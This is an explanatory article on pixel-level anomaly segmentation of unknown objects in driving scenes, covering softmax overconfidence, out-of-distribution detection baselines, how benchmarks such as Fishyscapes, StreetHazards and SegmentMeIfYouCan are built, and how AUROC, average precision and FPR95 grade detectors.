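# Pixel-level anomaly segmentation of unknown objects in driving scenes

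## What it means to find an unknown object pixel by pixel

Anomaly segmentation is the computer vision task of marking every pixel in an image that belongs to an object outside the classes a network has learned to label. Much of the work concerns driving, where the software that interprets camera images uses a short, fixed list of classes, but the road may hold a sofa, a deer or fallen cargo. The task combines semantic segmentation and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which are both older. In semantic segmentation, a network assigns every pixel one class from a fixed list. In OOD detection, a system judges whether an input belongs to the kinds of data the network saw in training. Researchers first studied OOD detection on whole images.

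### A closed list of classes

The usual list of classes for driving comes from Cityscapes. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, recorded street scenes from a moving car in 50 cities, most of them German. Annotators outlined everything visible in 5,000 of the images, which took more than an hour and a half per image. The team defined 30 classes but left the rare ones out of the benchmark, which uses 19. Six of these are vehicles (car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle), and two are for people ("person" for someone on foot and "rider" for someone on a bicycle or a horse). The other eleven cover the surroundings: sky, vegetation, terrain, road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic sign and traffic light.

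Cityscapes gives a "void" label to anything that fits none of its classes, and void pixels are ignored in both training and evaluation. One void label, "dynamic", covers movable things such as luggage, animals, chairs and rubbish bins. A woman on horseback is labelled a rider, for example, but her horse is void. The training images may well contain a few dogs and suitcases, but the network has no output class for them, and training doesn't penalise any prediction on their pixels.

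For each pixel $x$ the network computes one raw number per class, the logit $f_k(x)$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp f_k(x)}{\sum_i \exp f_i(x)}$$

The 19 probabilities add up to one, and the pixel takes the label with the largest. The formula has no option for "none of these". Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the gaps between logits matter, and the exponential magnifies those gaps. If the logit for "person" is 4 above the other 18, which are all equal, softmax gives "person" 75%. If the gap is 6, it gives 96%, whether the pixel matched "person" strongly or matched it weakly and everything else even less.

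In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) gave a leading segmentation network of the time a street scene containing a tiger. The network labelled the unfamiliar animal "person" with high confidence.

Adding a class for everything else may not solve the problem, because that class learns the look of whatever else is in its training images, and a new object need not resemble it. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) tested a version of this approach on StreetHazards, a set of simulated driving scenes introduced in the paper, where one of the 12 training classes was "background". The paper used the probability of that class as the anomaly score, which should be higher the less a pixel fits the known classes. The score ranked an anomalous pixel above a normal one about 59% of the time, compared with 50%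 for guessing.

### Detection on whole images

Most later detectors start from a simple anomaly score that requires no retraining, the negative of the maximum softmax probability (MSP), $-\max_k p_k(x)$. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, though they accepted that softmax probabilities are poor measures of confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average. But they found that unfamiliar inputs tend to get a somewhat lower top probability than familiar ones, and a detector needs only this difference.

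They measured it with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a random OOD image gets a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one. A network trained on the ten object classes of small photographs in CIFAR-10 separated its own test images from pictures of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. A network trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 reached 91%. The digit classifier separated digits from typeface characters with an AUROC of 85%, even though it gave those characters an average top probability of 92%. So the ranking can be useful even when the probability is badly wrong. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the baseline as still hard to beat.

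The baseline uses a classifier as it comes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, changed the classifier. Nobody can know in advance which anomalies a system will meet, but unrelated images are cheap, and the idea of outlier exposure is to train on a large pile of them so that the network learns to be unsure. For a classifier with $k$ classes the objective is

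$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\left[-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\log p_c(x')\right]$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary classification loss on labelled images. The right-hand term is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output on an outlier $x'$. It is smallest when every class gets probability $1/k$, and it grows quickly if the network puts nearly all the probability on one class, because the logarithms of the other classes' probabilities become large negative numbers. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images, which left classification accuracy almost unchanged. For datasets with classes of very unequal size, the paper suggests using the class frequencies as the target instead of the uniform distribution, though its own experiments did not need this.

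For CIFAR-10, the outliers were web images, excluding any that also appeared in CIFAR, and the test anomalies came from other datasets. With the threshold set to catch 95% of anomalous images, the share of normal images wrongly flagged (FPR95) fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. For CIFAR-100, it fell only from 62.7% to 38.5%. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers could detect emojis. Noisy, distorted images did not work as outliers, because the network memorised the noise pattern and did not get better at detecting other anomalies.

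Blum and colleagues object to relying on a large stock of outliers, which they consider unrealistic in an open world. Part of their concern is that if the training outliers resemble those in the test, it is unclear from a good score whether the model detects unfamiliar things in general or has only learned what two particular datasets look like. The emoji result partly addresses this concern, since emojis look very different from natural photographs, but it doesn't establish how varied the training outliers must be for a detector to recognize whatever lies on a road.

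### WildDash, a halfway house

Research moved from photographs of single objects to road scenes before it moved from whole images to regions. In 2018 Zendel, Honauer and colleagues introduced *WildDash*, a test for segmentation networks built from dashcam videos shot around the world, with frames chosen for hazards such as fog, glare or a smeared windscreen. They added 15 "negative" images, on which they expected a network to fail, to 141 such scenes in the hidden test set. Five were altered street scenes, including one upside down and one with inverted colours. Five were noise or near-empty pictures, such as a close-up of a white wall. The other five were out of scope, and included an aquarium, an anthill and an indoor group photo.

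These images were awkward to grade because even an upside-down street contains a recognisable sky, so the benchmark accepts either a label that fits or "invalid". Krešo, Oršić and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Semantic Segmentation with Ladder-DenseNet Models*, concluded that a competitive entry would need some way to detect OOD patches. They trained one network on several kinds of scene and treated a region as OOD if it received, say, an indoor label. Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection for semantic segmentation*, instead used general photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, and trained their network to mark every pixel of them as an outlier. *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift* (2019), which used pasted-in ImageNet crops as outliers, reported the best results until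 then on the negative images and the highest overall score. Its method was weak on small objects, which the paper attributed to working at half resolution.

Fifteen images are a weak basis for any ranking, and none of them shows a strange object in an otherwise ordinary street. *Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation* (2022) calls WildDash a precursor of the later anomaly datasets, which seems right. The same paper shows that whole-image outliers are still hard to evaluate. Its model had the best score on ordinary scenes in the successor dataset, WildDash 2, but did worse on the negative images, apparently because it recognized more real content in them than its rivals did.

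### One score for every pixel

When the anomaly is an object within a normal scene, the method has to output a map of scores. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, write that most image-level methods adapt easily, by treating each pixel as a potential anomaly. Blum and colleagues call the adaptation far from trivial. Each claim is right for some methods. The MSP carries over directly, since a segmentation network already computes a softmax at each pixel. Methods that run the network many times, or that need a second network to generate artificial outliers, are harder to adapt to images as large as street scenes.

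A Cityscapes image measures 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so a network with 19 classes produces about 40 million logits per image, compared with ten for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The 1,500 test images of StreetHazards contain about 1.4 billion pixels. Their scores would not all fit in memory, so Hendrycks and colleagues had to compute their metrics for each image and average the results.

Anomalies are also far rarer among pixels than among test images. The outlier-exposure experiments used one anomalous image for every five normal ones. In the validation set of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, a collection of real street scenes, Chan and colleagues count 0.23% of pixels as anomalous and 81.13% as normal (the rest are void), or roughly one to 350. If a detector catches 95% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of everything normal, about four in five of its alarms are genuine at one to five, but only about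 one in twenty at one to 350. The share of anomalous pixels ranges from 0.07% in one dataset of small road obstacles to 13.83% in the anomaly dataset that Chan and colleagues built, so a result on one is weak evidence of performance on another.

False alarms also cluster at the borders between known classes. Where a car meets the road, the network splits its probability between the two. A border pixel divided evenly between them has a maximum probability of 50%, so its MSP anomaly score is higher than that of a tiger labelled "person" at 90%. On StreetHazards, Hendrycks and colleagues found that the MSP gave high anomaly scores to the outlines of ordinary objects. Their alternative score, based on the largest logit, has the same problem, though less severely. Image classification has no equivalent problem, because separate photographs, such as those in CIFAR-10, share no borders.

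Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. A sofa may cover thousands of them, and a network that mistakes one for road will probably mistake most of the others, so thousands of pixels can amount to little more than a single test of the detector. Scoring each pixel separately also ignores that they form one object. In Chan and colleagues' anomaly set, the anomalous area ranges from 0.5% to 40% of an image, so one close-up can outweigh dozens of distant objects in any count of pixels.

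### What counts as an anomaly

Chan and colleagues use "anomaly" for an object in a driving scene that fits none of the class definitions in the training data. A car in a colour the network has never seen is still a car, so it is not an anomaly. In other fields, the word can mean a scratch on a factory part or diseased tissue in a brain scan.

An unknown object can be defined only as precisely as the known classes are. Chan and colleagues give cars, vans and rickshaws as an example where the known class has no exact boundary. The WildDash videos came from all over the world, so the annotators had to choose a class for such vehicles, and Zendel and colleagues put auto rickshaws under "motorcycle". A detector that flags an auto rickshaw as unknown would be wrong by that rule, even if every motorcycle in its training data had two wheels.

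Partly to get around such disputes, Chan and colleagues set a second task, finding obstacles, which they define as anything on the drivable road that a car must not hit, whether or not its class is known. A child in the road is therefore an obstacle but not an anomaly, because "person" is a known class, while a cow in a field beside the road is only an anomaly. The older Lost and Found dataset was made to study road hazards, so it includes children and bicycles. Both Chan and colleagues and Blum and colleagues removed those images before using the data to test anomaly detection.

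In domain shift, by contrast, the classes stay the same while the place, weather, light or camera changes. Cityscapes covers a narrow range of these conditions, since Cordts and colleagues deliberately did not record in heavy rain or snow. Zendel and colleagues measured the effect of domain shift with mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the number of pixels that both network and annotators assign to a class by the number that either assigns to it, then averages over the classes. A network trained on Cityscapes scored 63.79% on Cityscapes validation images and 15.4% on the WildDash test set. One trained on a similar number of images from Mapillary Vistas, a more varied street dataset, reached 27.4% on WildDash. Zendel and colleagues chose the WildDash frames to be difficult, so the drop is larger than an ordinary change of city would cause, but hardly any of it can come from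 unknown objects.

A snow-covered road can lower the network's confidence just as a sofa can, but an anomaly detector should flag only the sofa. Blum and colleagues found that changes in visual appearance misled several of the methods they tested. To separate such changes from unknown objects, Chan and colleagues labelled doubtful regions as void where the scene differs strongly from Cityscapes, and left 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather out of their experiments. Their main obstacle set still includes some snow and night driving.

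## How the benchmark scenes and their labels are made

Testing a detector requires road scenes that contain unfamiliar objects, with an outline around each one. In *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, a survey of 16 datasets, Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2023) note that unknown objects rarely appear in ordinary recordings, so someone has to choose and place them. Nobody can record the truly dangerous situations. Research teams have tried four ways to create these scenes: staging objects on real roads, pasting cut-out objects into existing photographs, rendering whole scenes in a simulator, and removing a familiar class from the training data so that it counts as unknown. A later benchmark also collected photographs from the web. Each approach makes a different part of the test artificial, and the teams disagree about which part matters most.

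### Staging objects on real roads

The oldest of the datasets, Lost and Found, came out of research on lost cargo, much of it at the carmaker Daimler. For *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) used two side-by-side cameras to film objects on the road, such as a wooden pallet and a football, from a moving car. They recorded 112 sequences in 13 street settings, with 37 types of obstacle, and annotated every tenth frame, which gave 2,104 labelled frames. They chose settings with uneven roads, distant objects and strong changes in light.

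The labels suit the method the team wanted to test, which compared the two camera views to find surfaces that rise from the ground and so only had to tell free road from obstacles. Annotators outlined the obstacles finely and the road coarsely, and did not label buildings, trees or parked cars. The team also treated some very flat objects, less than 5 cm high, as harmless and left them out of its results. That makes sense for a car, which can drive over a thin plank, but the plank is still an anomaly because it fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes.

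Blum and colleagues found these labels too limited for testing anomaly detection. Objects differ plainly from asphalt in texture, so a detector can more easily score them as more anomalous than the road than as more anomalous than the details of a building façade. Labels that stop at the edge of the road can't test the harder comparison. For Fishyscapes Lost and Found, they relabelled a selection of the frames, sorting every pixel into object, background (anything in a Cityscapes class) or void (anything else). They dropped the children and bicycles, as well as frames without objects, and thinned out the repetitive sequences. This left 100 public validation images and 275 hidden test images, from separate locations.

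Staging makes the light, shadows and camera effects realistic, but it produces few distinct scenes. Chan and colleagues count only 12 scenes and seven kinds of object in Fishyscapes Lost and Found. The objects are mostly small and near the centre of the image, so a detector would score better by favouring that region. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the original recordings come from a single city and that only nine of the objects in the test frames are missing from the training frames, so teams may train on many of the test objects. This overlap matters less for a network trained only on Cityscapes, which has no class for any of the objects once the children and bicycles are removed.

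Papers also disagree about how closely the scenes resemble Cityscapes. The cameras match, but Blum and colleagues call the scenery very different, citing its small residential streets, industrial areas and large car parks. In a later paper, Chan and colleagues, who include Blum, write that the scenes do not differ considerably from Cityscapes, and they use this to explain why some simple detectors do comparatively well on them. They were probably comparing the scenes with photographs from all over the world, which make a car park near Stuttgart look much like a Cityscapes street.

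### Pasting objects into photographs

Pasting objects into labelled images takes much less work, because the outline of each pasted object serves as its label and nobody has to annotate the new image. For Fishyscapes Static, Blum and colleagues took the validation images of Cityscapes, which were already fully labelled, and added objects cut out of Pascal VOC, an older collection of photographs in which annotators had outlined everyday objects. They used 12 classes: aeroplane, bird, boat, bottle, cat, chair, cow, dog, horse, sheep, sofa and television. They made 1,000 hidden test images and 30 public ones, with different objects in the two sets.

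Blum and colleagues chose these classes on the grounds that they cannot be found in Cityscapes. None is in its class list, but its void label covers animals and chairs, so a few of them may have appeared in a network's training images. Void pixels in the original street scenes may likewise be borderline cases, so the benchmark ignores them.

A program set the size and position of each object at random. Mammals appear more often in the lower half of the image, and birds and aeroplanes in the upper half, but otherwise an object can appear anywhere except on the recording car. The team wanted every pixel to have a similar chance of being anomalous. This removes the advantage a detector can get from the predictable object positions in Lost and Found, but it occasionally puts an object somewhere unrealistic, such as a cow in front of an upstairs window.

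Pasting also makes cheating possible. Since the original Cityscapes images are public, a program could compare each test image with its original and mark whatever had changed. Blum and colleagues guard against this by adding artificial fog to some of the images. By their description, the fog goes on the pixels of the original scene, so a pasted object may look unnaturally clear in front of it. A detector could also learn to spot traces of the pasting instead of unknown objects. According to Bogdoll and colleagues, Fishyscapes checks for this by including pasted objects from known classes, such as cars, because a detector that flags them is reacting to the pasting.

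To keep the objects in Fishyscapes Web new, a script would search the web every three months for recently uploaded pictures with transparent backgrounds and paste them into Cityscapes scenes. The only manual step was removing unsuitable pictures, such as those with decorative borders. Web pictures vary more in colour than Pascal VOC photographs, so the team softened the edges of each object, matched its brightness and colours to the street and added colour noise. A later edition also blurred the objects to imitate motion and depth. The team planned to keep improving the blending and didn't release the images.

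Hendrycks and colleagues still consider pasted objects a poor test. They argue that wrong lighting, odd orientation and visible edges give an object away, and that existing tools for detecting manipulated photographs are good at finding such traces. They drew the direction of the light by hand on a Fishyscapes image to show that the light on the pasted object doesn't match the light on the street. They are right about the lighting, since Blum and colleagues skipped the step that would correct shadows and lighting because it requires a 3D model of each object.

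Hendrycks and colleagues did not measure how much a detector gains from the traces that pasting leaves. Blum and colleagues kept the real Lost and Found images in the benchmark partly to find out. A detector that has only learned to spot pasting should do well on Static and badly on real photographs. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pasting, because the real objects are also smaller and the streets are different.

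### Rendering the whole scene

Hendrycks and colleagues avoided pasting objects into existing images. They spent several months adapting CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to render 3D models of objects together with the streets of a virtual town, under the same sun, clouds or rain. The resulting dataset, StreetHazards, has 5,125 training images from three towns, 1,031 validation images from a fourth, and 1,500 test images from two others. Only the test images contain anomalies, which come from 250 3D models.

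The 12 training classes are road, street lines, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic sign, vegetation, pedestrian, vehicle and background. Because this list differs from that of Cityscapes and the streets look computer-generated, in practice teams train a new network on the rendered images before testing it. Rendering has an advantage over pasting because the same renderer produces both the street and the object, so a network can't detect the object just by its artificial look. However, the objects come from different 3D model libraries than the towns, so they may still differ somewhat in texture or detail.

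Simulation also lets the designers control which objects appear in the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded playground equipment and many trees and plants from the anomalies because the virtual towns already contained them. But some anomalies still overlap with the training classes. "Vehicle" is a training class, yet the anomalies include fire trucks, motorcycles and trailers. The benchmark therefore penalizes a network for confidently labeling a fire truck "vehicle", even though that label is reasonable.

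The other anomalies include kangaroos, dinosaurs, pirate ships, bathtubs, harps and a lunar module. The paper's main text describes the anomalies as realistic, but Hendrycks and colleagues admit at the end of an appendix that the objects may not be their natural size or stand where such things are likely to occur. Bogdoll and colleagues find many of the objects implausibly placed or scaled, and most of them in parts of the scene that don't matter for driving. In CARLA-WildLife, a later dataset from the same simulator, all the objects are on the road ahead.

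An object's position can also affect how easily it is detected. Galesso, Bravo and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that a segmentation network labels a pixel partly by what surrounds it, and that it might label a large animal in the middle of the road as a vehicle because vehicles usually appear there. An object in an implausible position lacks this misleading context, so it could be easier to detect than it would be on a real road, although nobody has tested this on StreetHazards by moving the same objects around. StreetHazards solves the lighting problem that Hendrycks and colleagues raised against Fishyscapes, but both datasets share the problem of unnatural object sizes and positions.

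### Holding out a familiar class

Hendrycks and colleagues built BDD-Anomaly from BDD100K, a large collection of driving photographs from the United States. They treated three of its classes (motorcycle, train and bicycle) as unknown and moved every image containing one of them into the test set. BDD-Anomaly has 6,280 training images, 910 validation images and 810 test images. Together with StreetHazards, it forms the Combined Anomalous Object Segmentation (CAOS) benchmark. The rendered scenes in StreetHazards are meant to provide variety, and the photographs in BDD-Anomaly are meant to provide realism.

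The method needs no new outlines, and the bicycles appear in realistic places with lighting that matches the scene. The images include snow, rain and night scenes. Moving whole images out of the training set is also stricter than leaving an object without a class, as Cityscapes does with dogs. As long as the original annotators missed no bicycles, the network never sees one during training, labelled or unlabelled.

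But any real driving system would recognize the objects treated as unknown. Bogdoll and colleagues object that anomalies made this way are not rare in the real world. The choice of held-out classes also affects the difficulty, since a train looks rather like a bus, which remains a known class. The Vistas-NP dataset, built the same way in 2020, has more than 11,000 test images and holds out all human classes to avoid such resemblances.

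The three classes also differ greatly in size. Hendrycks and colleagues count 10,229 bicycles, 4,296 motorcycles and 180 trains in BDD100K. If the test images have similar proportions, about 70% of the anomalies are bicycles and about 1% are trains, so a BDD-Anomaly score mostly measures how well a method finds bicycles and motorcycles.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend the dataset because it has far more individual objects than Lost and Found, though in three categories, and because the objects are not limited to small debris. Chan and colleagues consider three classes too few and found ordinary objects mislabelled as trains or bicycles. They also note that Cityscapes contains all three classes, so the networks most teams use have already been trained on the supposed anomalies. For these reasons, they ran no experiments on the dataset. Having more individual objects makes a score steadier,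 but testing on many bicycles reveals little about how a detector would handle a different kind of object, such as a sofa.

Benchmarks also draw on odd objects that older datasets label "void" or "miscellaneous". For CODA, a group of datasets from 2022, people reviewed such objects along with candidates proposed by an automatic method. According to Bogdoll and colleagues, CODA marks the anomalies only with boxes, which are too coarse for grading predictions for individual pixels.

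### Real photographs from the web and the road

Chan and colleagues built SegmentMeIfYouCan because they thought none of the earlier datasets was good enough. Fishyscapes and CAOS added synthetic images to make up for the small variety of their real ones, but Chan and colleagues consider such images neither realistic nor representative of what happens on roads. Their benchmark uses only real photographs, in two tracks.

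The anomaly track, RoadAnomaly21, has 100 test images from the web, each showing a different scene. They contain 26 types of unknown object, including elephants, tractors, a tent and a piano. The team started from an older dataset, RoadAnomaly, which Galesso and colleagues describe as 60 labelled web images. The team removed images that were low quality or had no clear road, corrected the labels, added a void class and collected 68 new images. At least three people reviewed each labelled image.

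Annotators labelled an object as an anomaly if it could not be clearly assigned to any of the 19 Cityscapes classes. The exceptions were things of no interest as anomalies in a street scene, such as mountains, water in the background and street lights, which they labelled as void. The annotators therefore had to judge which unknown things deserve attention. Flagging a void region, such as a distant lake, does not change a detector's score.

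Chan and colleagues also include rickshaws among the unknown vehicles. WildDash counts auto rickshaws as motorcycles, so a detector that flags an auto rickshaw as unknown could be right on Chan and colleagues' dataset but wrong on WildDash.

The RoadAnomaly21 team describes its scenes as a random sample of openly licensed web images that show a street with at least one anomaly. The scenes were not staged, but they don't fairly represent what a car encounters, because people choose to photograph unusual things, such as an elephant on a road, and tend to frame them prominently. This probably helps explain why anomalies take up much more of the image than in the staged datasets.

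The obstacle track, RoadObstacle21, again uses staged scenes. It has 327 test images from Switzerland and Germany, 222 of them new and 105 from earlier work by some of the same researchers. The team placed 31 types of object, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, on roads of asphalt, gravel and brick. Some of the roads are cracked, wet or covered in leaves. The annotators labelled the road surface "not obstacle", including patches that look different from the rest, and labelled everything standing on the road and surrounded by it "obstacle". Everything beyond the road is labelled void and does not count.

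The rule covers both known and unknown objects, but Chan and colleagues chose only objects that are also anomalies, so the track contains no pedestrians or bicycles as obstacles. It measures how well a detector finds unknown objects on a road, but does not test whether the detector would also report a person lying there.

### Comparing the datasets

The table's pixel shares for Fishyscapes Static and Web are calculated from the pixel counts of Blum and colleagues, excluding void pixels. The other shares come from Chan and colleagues, who include void pixels in the total. The number of object types for Fishyscapes Lost and Found also comes from Chan and colleagues.

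| Dataset | Labelled images | Unknown objects | Anomalous pixels | Realism | Test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 1,036 training and validation, 1,068 test | 37 types | 0.12% (test) | Real scenes, staged objects | Public |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 100 validation, 275 test | 7 types | 0.23% (validation) | Real scenes, staged objects | Hidden, as are the test images |
| Fishyscapes Static | 30 validation, 1,000 test | 12 classes | About 2.4% | Real scenes, pasted objects | Hidden, as are the test images |
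| Fishyscapes Web | Changes by edition | Changes by edition | About 2.7% (March 2019) | Real scenes, pasted objects | Hidden, as are the test images |
| StreetHazards | 1,500 test | 250 3D models | Not given | Fully rendered | Public |
| BDD-Anomaly | 810 test | 3 classes | 0.83% | Real scenes, familiar objects held out | Public |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 10 validation, 100 test | 26 types | 13.83% | Real web photographs | Hidden, but the images are public |
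| RoadObstacle21 | 30 validation, 327 test | 31 types | 0.12% | Real scenes, staged objects | Hidden, but the images are public |

The figures in the column on unknown objects are not directly comparable because the teams count differently. For Lost and Found, Pinggera and colleagues give 37 obstacle types, Bogdoll and colleagues give 42, and Chan and colleagues give nine. The last figure falls to seven when Chan and colleagues remove the images with children and bicycles, so they presumably grouped similar objects together. They present the 31 types in RoadObstacle21 as a large advance on nine, but Lost and Found has more than 31 by its makers' own count.

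Chan and colleagues also criticize Lost and Found for repetition. Many of its frames come from the same video, and Chan and colleagues show pairs that are almost identical, with the same object at about the same distance. When RoadObstacle21 repeats a scene, the distance to the object changes noticeably. The paper makes a similar complaint about BDD-Anomaly, but its own figures list 810 different scenes for that dataset's 810 images. BDD-Anomaly is more fairly criticized for its narrow choice of objects.

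None of the datasets is large, real and varied at once. StreetHazards has the most kinds of object but the least realistic scenes. RoadAnomaly21 has real scenes and varied objects, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that its hundred images cover only a small part of what can turn up on a road, and they state that a good result does not certify a system for use. A detector that does well on several of these datasets deserves more trust than one that leads on a single dataset, because each way of building a dataset leaves different clues that a detector could exploit.

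Benchmarks with similar names are easy to confuse when comparing results. RoadAnomaly and RoadAnomaly21 differ in both images and labels. Even results reported under the same name may come from different images. Galesso and colleagues give Fishyscapes Lost and Found 1,203 test images, while Blum and colleagues give it 275. The larger number matches what Chan and colleagues report for the test frames of the original Lost and Found, although Pinggera and colleagues, who introduced the dataset, give 1,068.

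### Hidden labels and the state of the leaderboards

Blum and colleagues keep their test data secret because a team with both the ordinary images and the anomalies could train a detector that learns only to tell the two datasets apart. They object to training on outliers partly for the same reason. The problem is milder in ordinary segmentation, where the test classes are supposed to match the training classes, than in anomaly segmentation, where the test objects are supposed to be new to the detector.

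Fishyscapes deals with this by keeping the test images secret as well as the labels. Teams submit a program for the organisers to run. The organisers can then rerun it on every new edition of Fishyscapes Web, with pictures that people uploaded after the team finished its work. This comes about as close as a benchmark can to the situation on the road, though it still relies on pasted objects.

SegmentMeIfYouCan requires less of its participants, who download the test images, run their own detector and send back the predictions for grading. The labels are secret, but the images are public, and 100 images are few enough to label by hand. Some of the labels were also already public in an earlier form. If 68 of the 100 images in RoadAnomaly21 are new, about a third come from the older RoadAnomaly, which was published with its annotations.

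Hiding the test images also does less to keep a benchmark fair when the objects in them come from a public dataset. The test images of Fishyscapes Static are hidden, but anyone can download Pascal VOC and train a detector on cut-outs of the same 12 classes. Blum and colleagues avoided Pascal VOC when they trained their own detectors on outliers, because it might have given them an unfair advantage. SegmentMeIfYouCan allows extra training data with objects from outside the Cityscapes classes, and Chan and colleagues mark which detectors used it. They also caution that researchers may gradually fit their methods to the benchmark even without seeing the labels.

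All labels for CAOS and the original Lost and Found are public. Teams can score their own detectors immediately and study every error, which helps during development. But they can also choose the settings that happen to work best on the test images, and readers cannot tell whether they did. Chan and colleagues list the lack of a public leaderboard as one of the faults of CAOS.

It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the public leaderboards in 2026. In 2021 Chan and colleagues divided the upkeep of SegmentMeIfYouCan among three research groups, so that someone would always be reachable, and stored the data in Zenodo, a public repository. The original Lost and Found website is down and the data is hard to find elsewhere, according to Hugging Face's *LostAndFoundDataset*, an unofficial copy. OoDIS, a later benchmark, reuses the test images of SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes Lost and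 Found, with new labels for separate objects. The competition on CodaLab, *OoDIS* (2024), was open in December of that year, with three entries for object detection and no closing date. It has its own server and labels, so this doesn't show that the two original leaderboards still accept entries.

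## How a map of anomaly scores is graded

A detector gives every pixel a number, while the annotators gave it one of three labels: anomalous, normal or void. To compare the two, a benchmark picks a threshold $\delta$ and flags every pixel whose score lies above it. Let $A$ be the anomalous pixels, $N$ the normal ones and $F(\delta)$ the flagged ones. Three ratios follow:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap F(\delta)|}{|A|},\qquad \text{FPR}=\frac{|N\cap F(\delta)|}{|N|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap F(\delta)|}{|A\cap F(\delta)|+|N\cap F(\delta)|}$$

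Recall, also called the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of anomalous pixels that the detector flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal pixels that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous. All three measures exclude void pixels.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. The standard pixel scores summarize this trade-off in different ways:

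$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(s(a)>s(n)\big),\qquad \text{AP}=\int \text{precision}\;d(\text{recall}),\qquad \text{FPR95}=\text{FPR}(\delta')\ \text{ where }\ \text{recall}(\delta')=0.95$$

Here $a$ is a random anomalous pixel, $n$ a random normal one and $s$ the anomaly score. Average precision (AP), which some papers call AUPR or AuPRC, equals the precision with the threshold set at an anomalous pixel's score, averaged over all anomalous pixels. A detector that assigns scores at random has an AUROC of 50%, but its AP is the share of graded pixels that are anomalous. An AP of 10% can therefore be poor on one dataset and far above chance on another.

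### How an AUROC of 89% goes with an AP of 11%

Images in StreetHazards are 720 by 1,280 pixels. If 0.12% of the pixels in one were anomalous, as in RoadObstacle21, and none were void, it would have about 1,106 anomalous pixels and 920,494 normal ones. A detector that catches 95% of the anomalous pixels at a false-positive rate of 5% would flag about 1,051 anomalous pixels and 46,000 normal ones, a precision of about 2%. For half of the flagged pixels to be anomalous at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.11%.

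On StreetHazards, Hendrycks and colleagues measured an AUROC of 89.3% for MaxLogit, the score based on the largest logit, but an AP of only 10.6%. They attribute the low AP of all their methods to class imbalance. They don't give the share of anomalous pixels in StreetHazards, but the example image shows how a high AUROC and a low AP can occur together. Suppose that a tenth of its anomalous pixels score higher than every normal pixel, and that each of the others scores higher than 88.1% of the normal pixels. The AUROC is then 89.3%. But about 110,000 normal pixels score higher than those other anomalous pixels, so precision is 1% or less once the threshold is low enough to include them. Those pixels add only about half a point to the AP, and the top tenth adds 10 points, for a total of about 10.5%.

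The same method can therefore look better or worse on a dataset depending on the metric. MaxLogit had an AUROC of 92.6% on BDD-Anomaly, higher than on StreetHazards, and its FPR95 was 14.0%, compared with 26.5% on StreetHazards. But its AP on BDD-Anomaly was only 5.4%. AP depends mostly on the highest-scoring pixels, while FPR95 depends on the anomalous pixels that are hardest to detect.

Blum and colleagues consider ROC-based scores unsuitable for such unbalanced data and rank detectors by AP. They also report FPR95, because the number of false alarms at high recall matters for safety. But FPR95 is a point on the ROC curve and has the same weakness as AUROC. It divides the number of false alarms by a huge number of normal pixels, so a seemingly low FPR95 of 5% can mean 46,000 false alarms in one image.

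The two scores can also rank methods in opposite orders. On RoadObstacle21, Chan and colleagues tested road inpainting, which erases patches of road, fills them in and looks for differences from the photograph. It reached an AP of 52.6% and an FPR95 of 47.1%. Image resynthesis, which rebuilds the whole scene from the predicted labels, had a lower AP (37.2%) but a far better FPR95 (4.7%). Road inpainting gives some obstacle pixels very high scores but scores others so low that it nearly misses them. The better choice depends on how many false alarms the rest of the car can tolerate.

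### What the void label removes

The void label also affects precision, because it removes normal pixels from the count. In RoadObstacle21, everything beyond the road is void, and 39.08% of pixels are graded as normal, compared with 15.31% in the version of the Lost and Found test set that Chan and colleagues use. In both datasets, 0.12% of pixels are anomalous. If the example image had the void share of RoadObstacle21, a false-positive rate of 5% would produce about 18,000 false alarms, and precision at 95% recall would be 5.5%. With the void share of Lost and Found, the same rate would produce about 7,000 false alarms, and precision would be 13%. An AP from one dataset is therefore not comparable with an AP from the other, even though obstacles take up the same share of the image in both.

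On the obstacle track, a detector could flag every tree and façade beside the road and still get a perfect score. That suits a task limited to the road, provided that the car can locate the road some other way.

Recent methods have far lower false-positive rates than the example assumes. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) reports an FPR95 of 0.04% on the obstacle track. In the example image, with RoadObstacle21's share of void pixels, that rate gives about 144 false pixels against 1,051 genuine ones.

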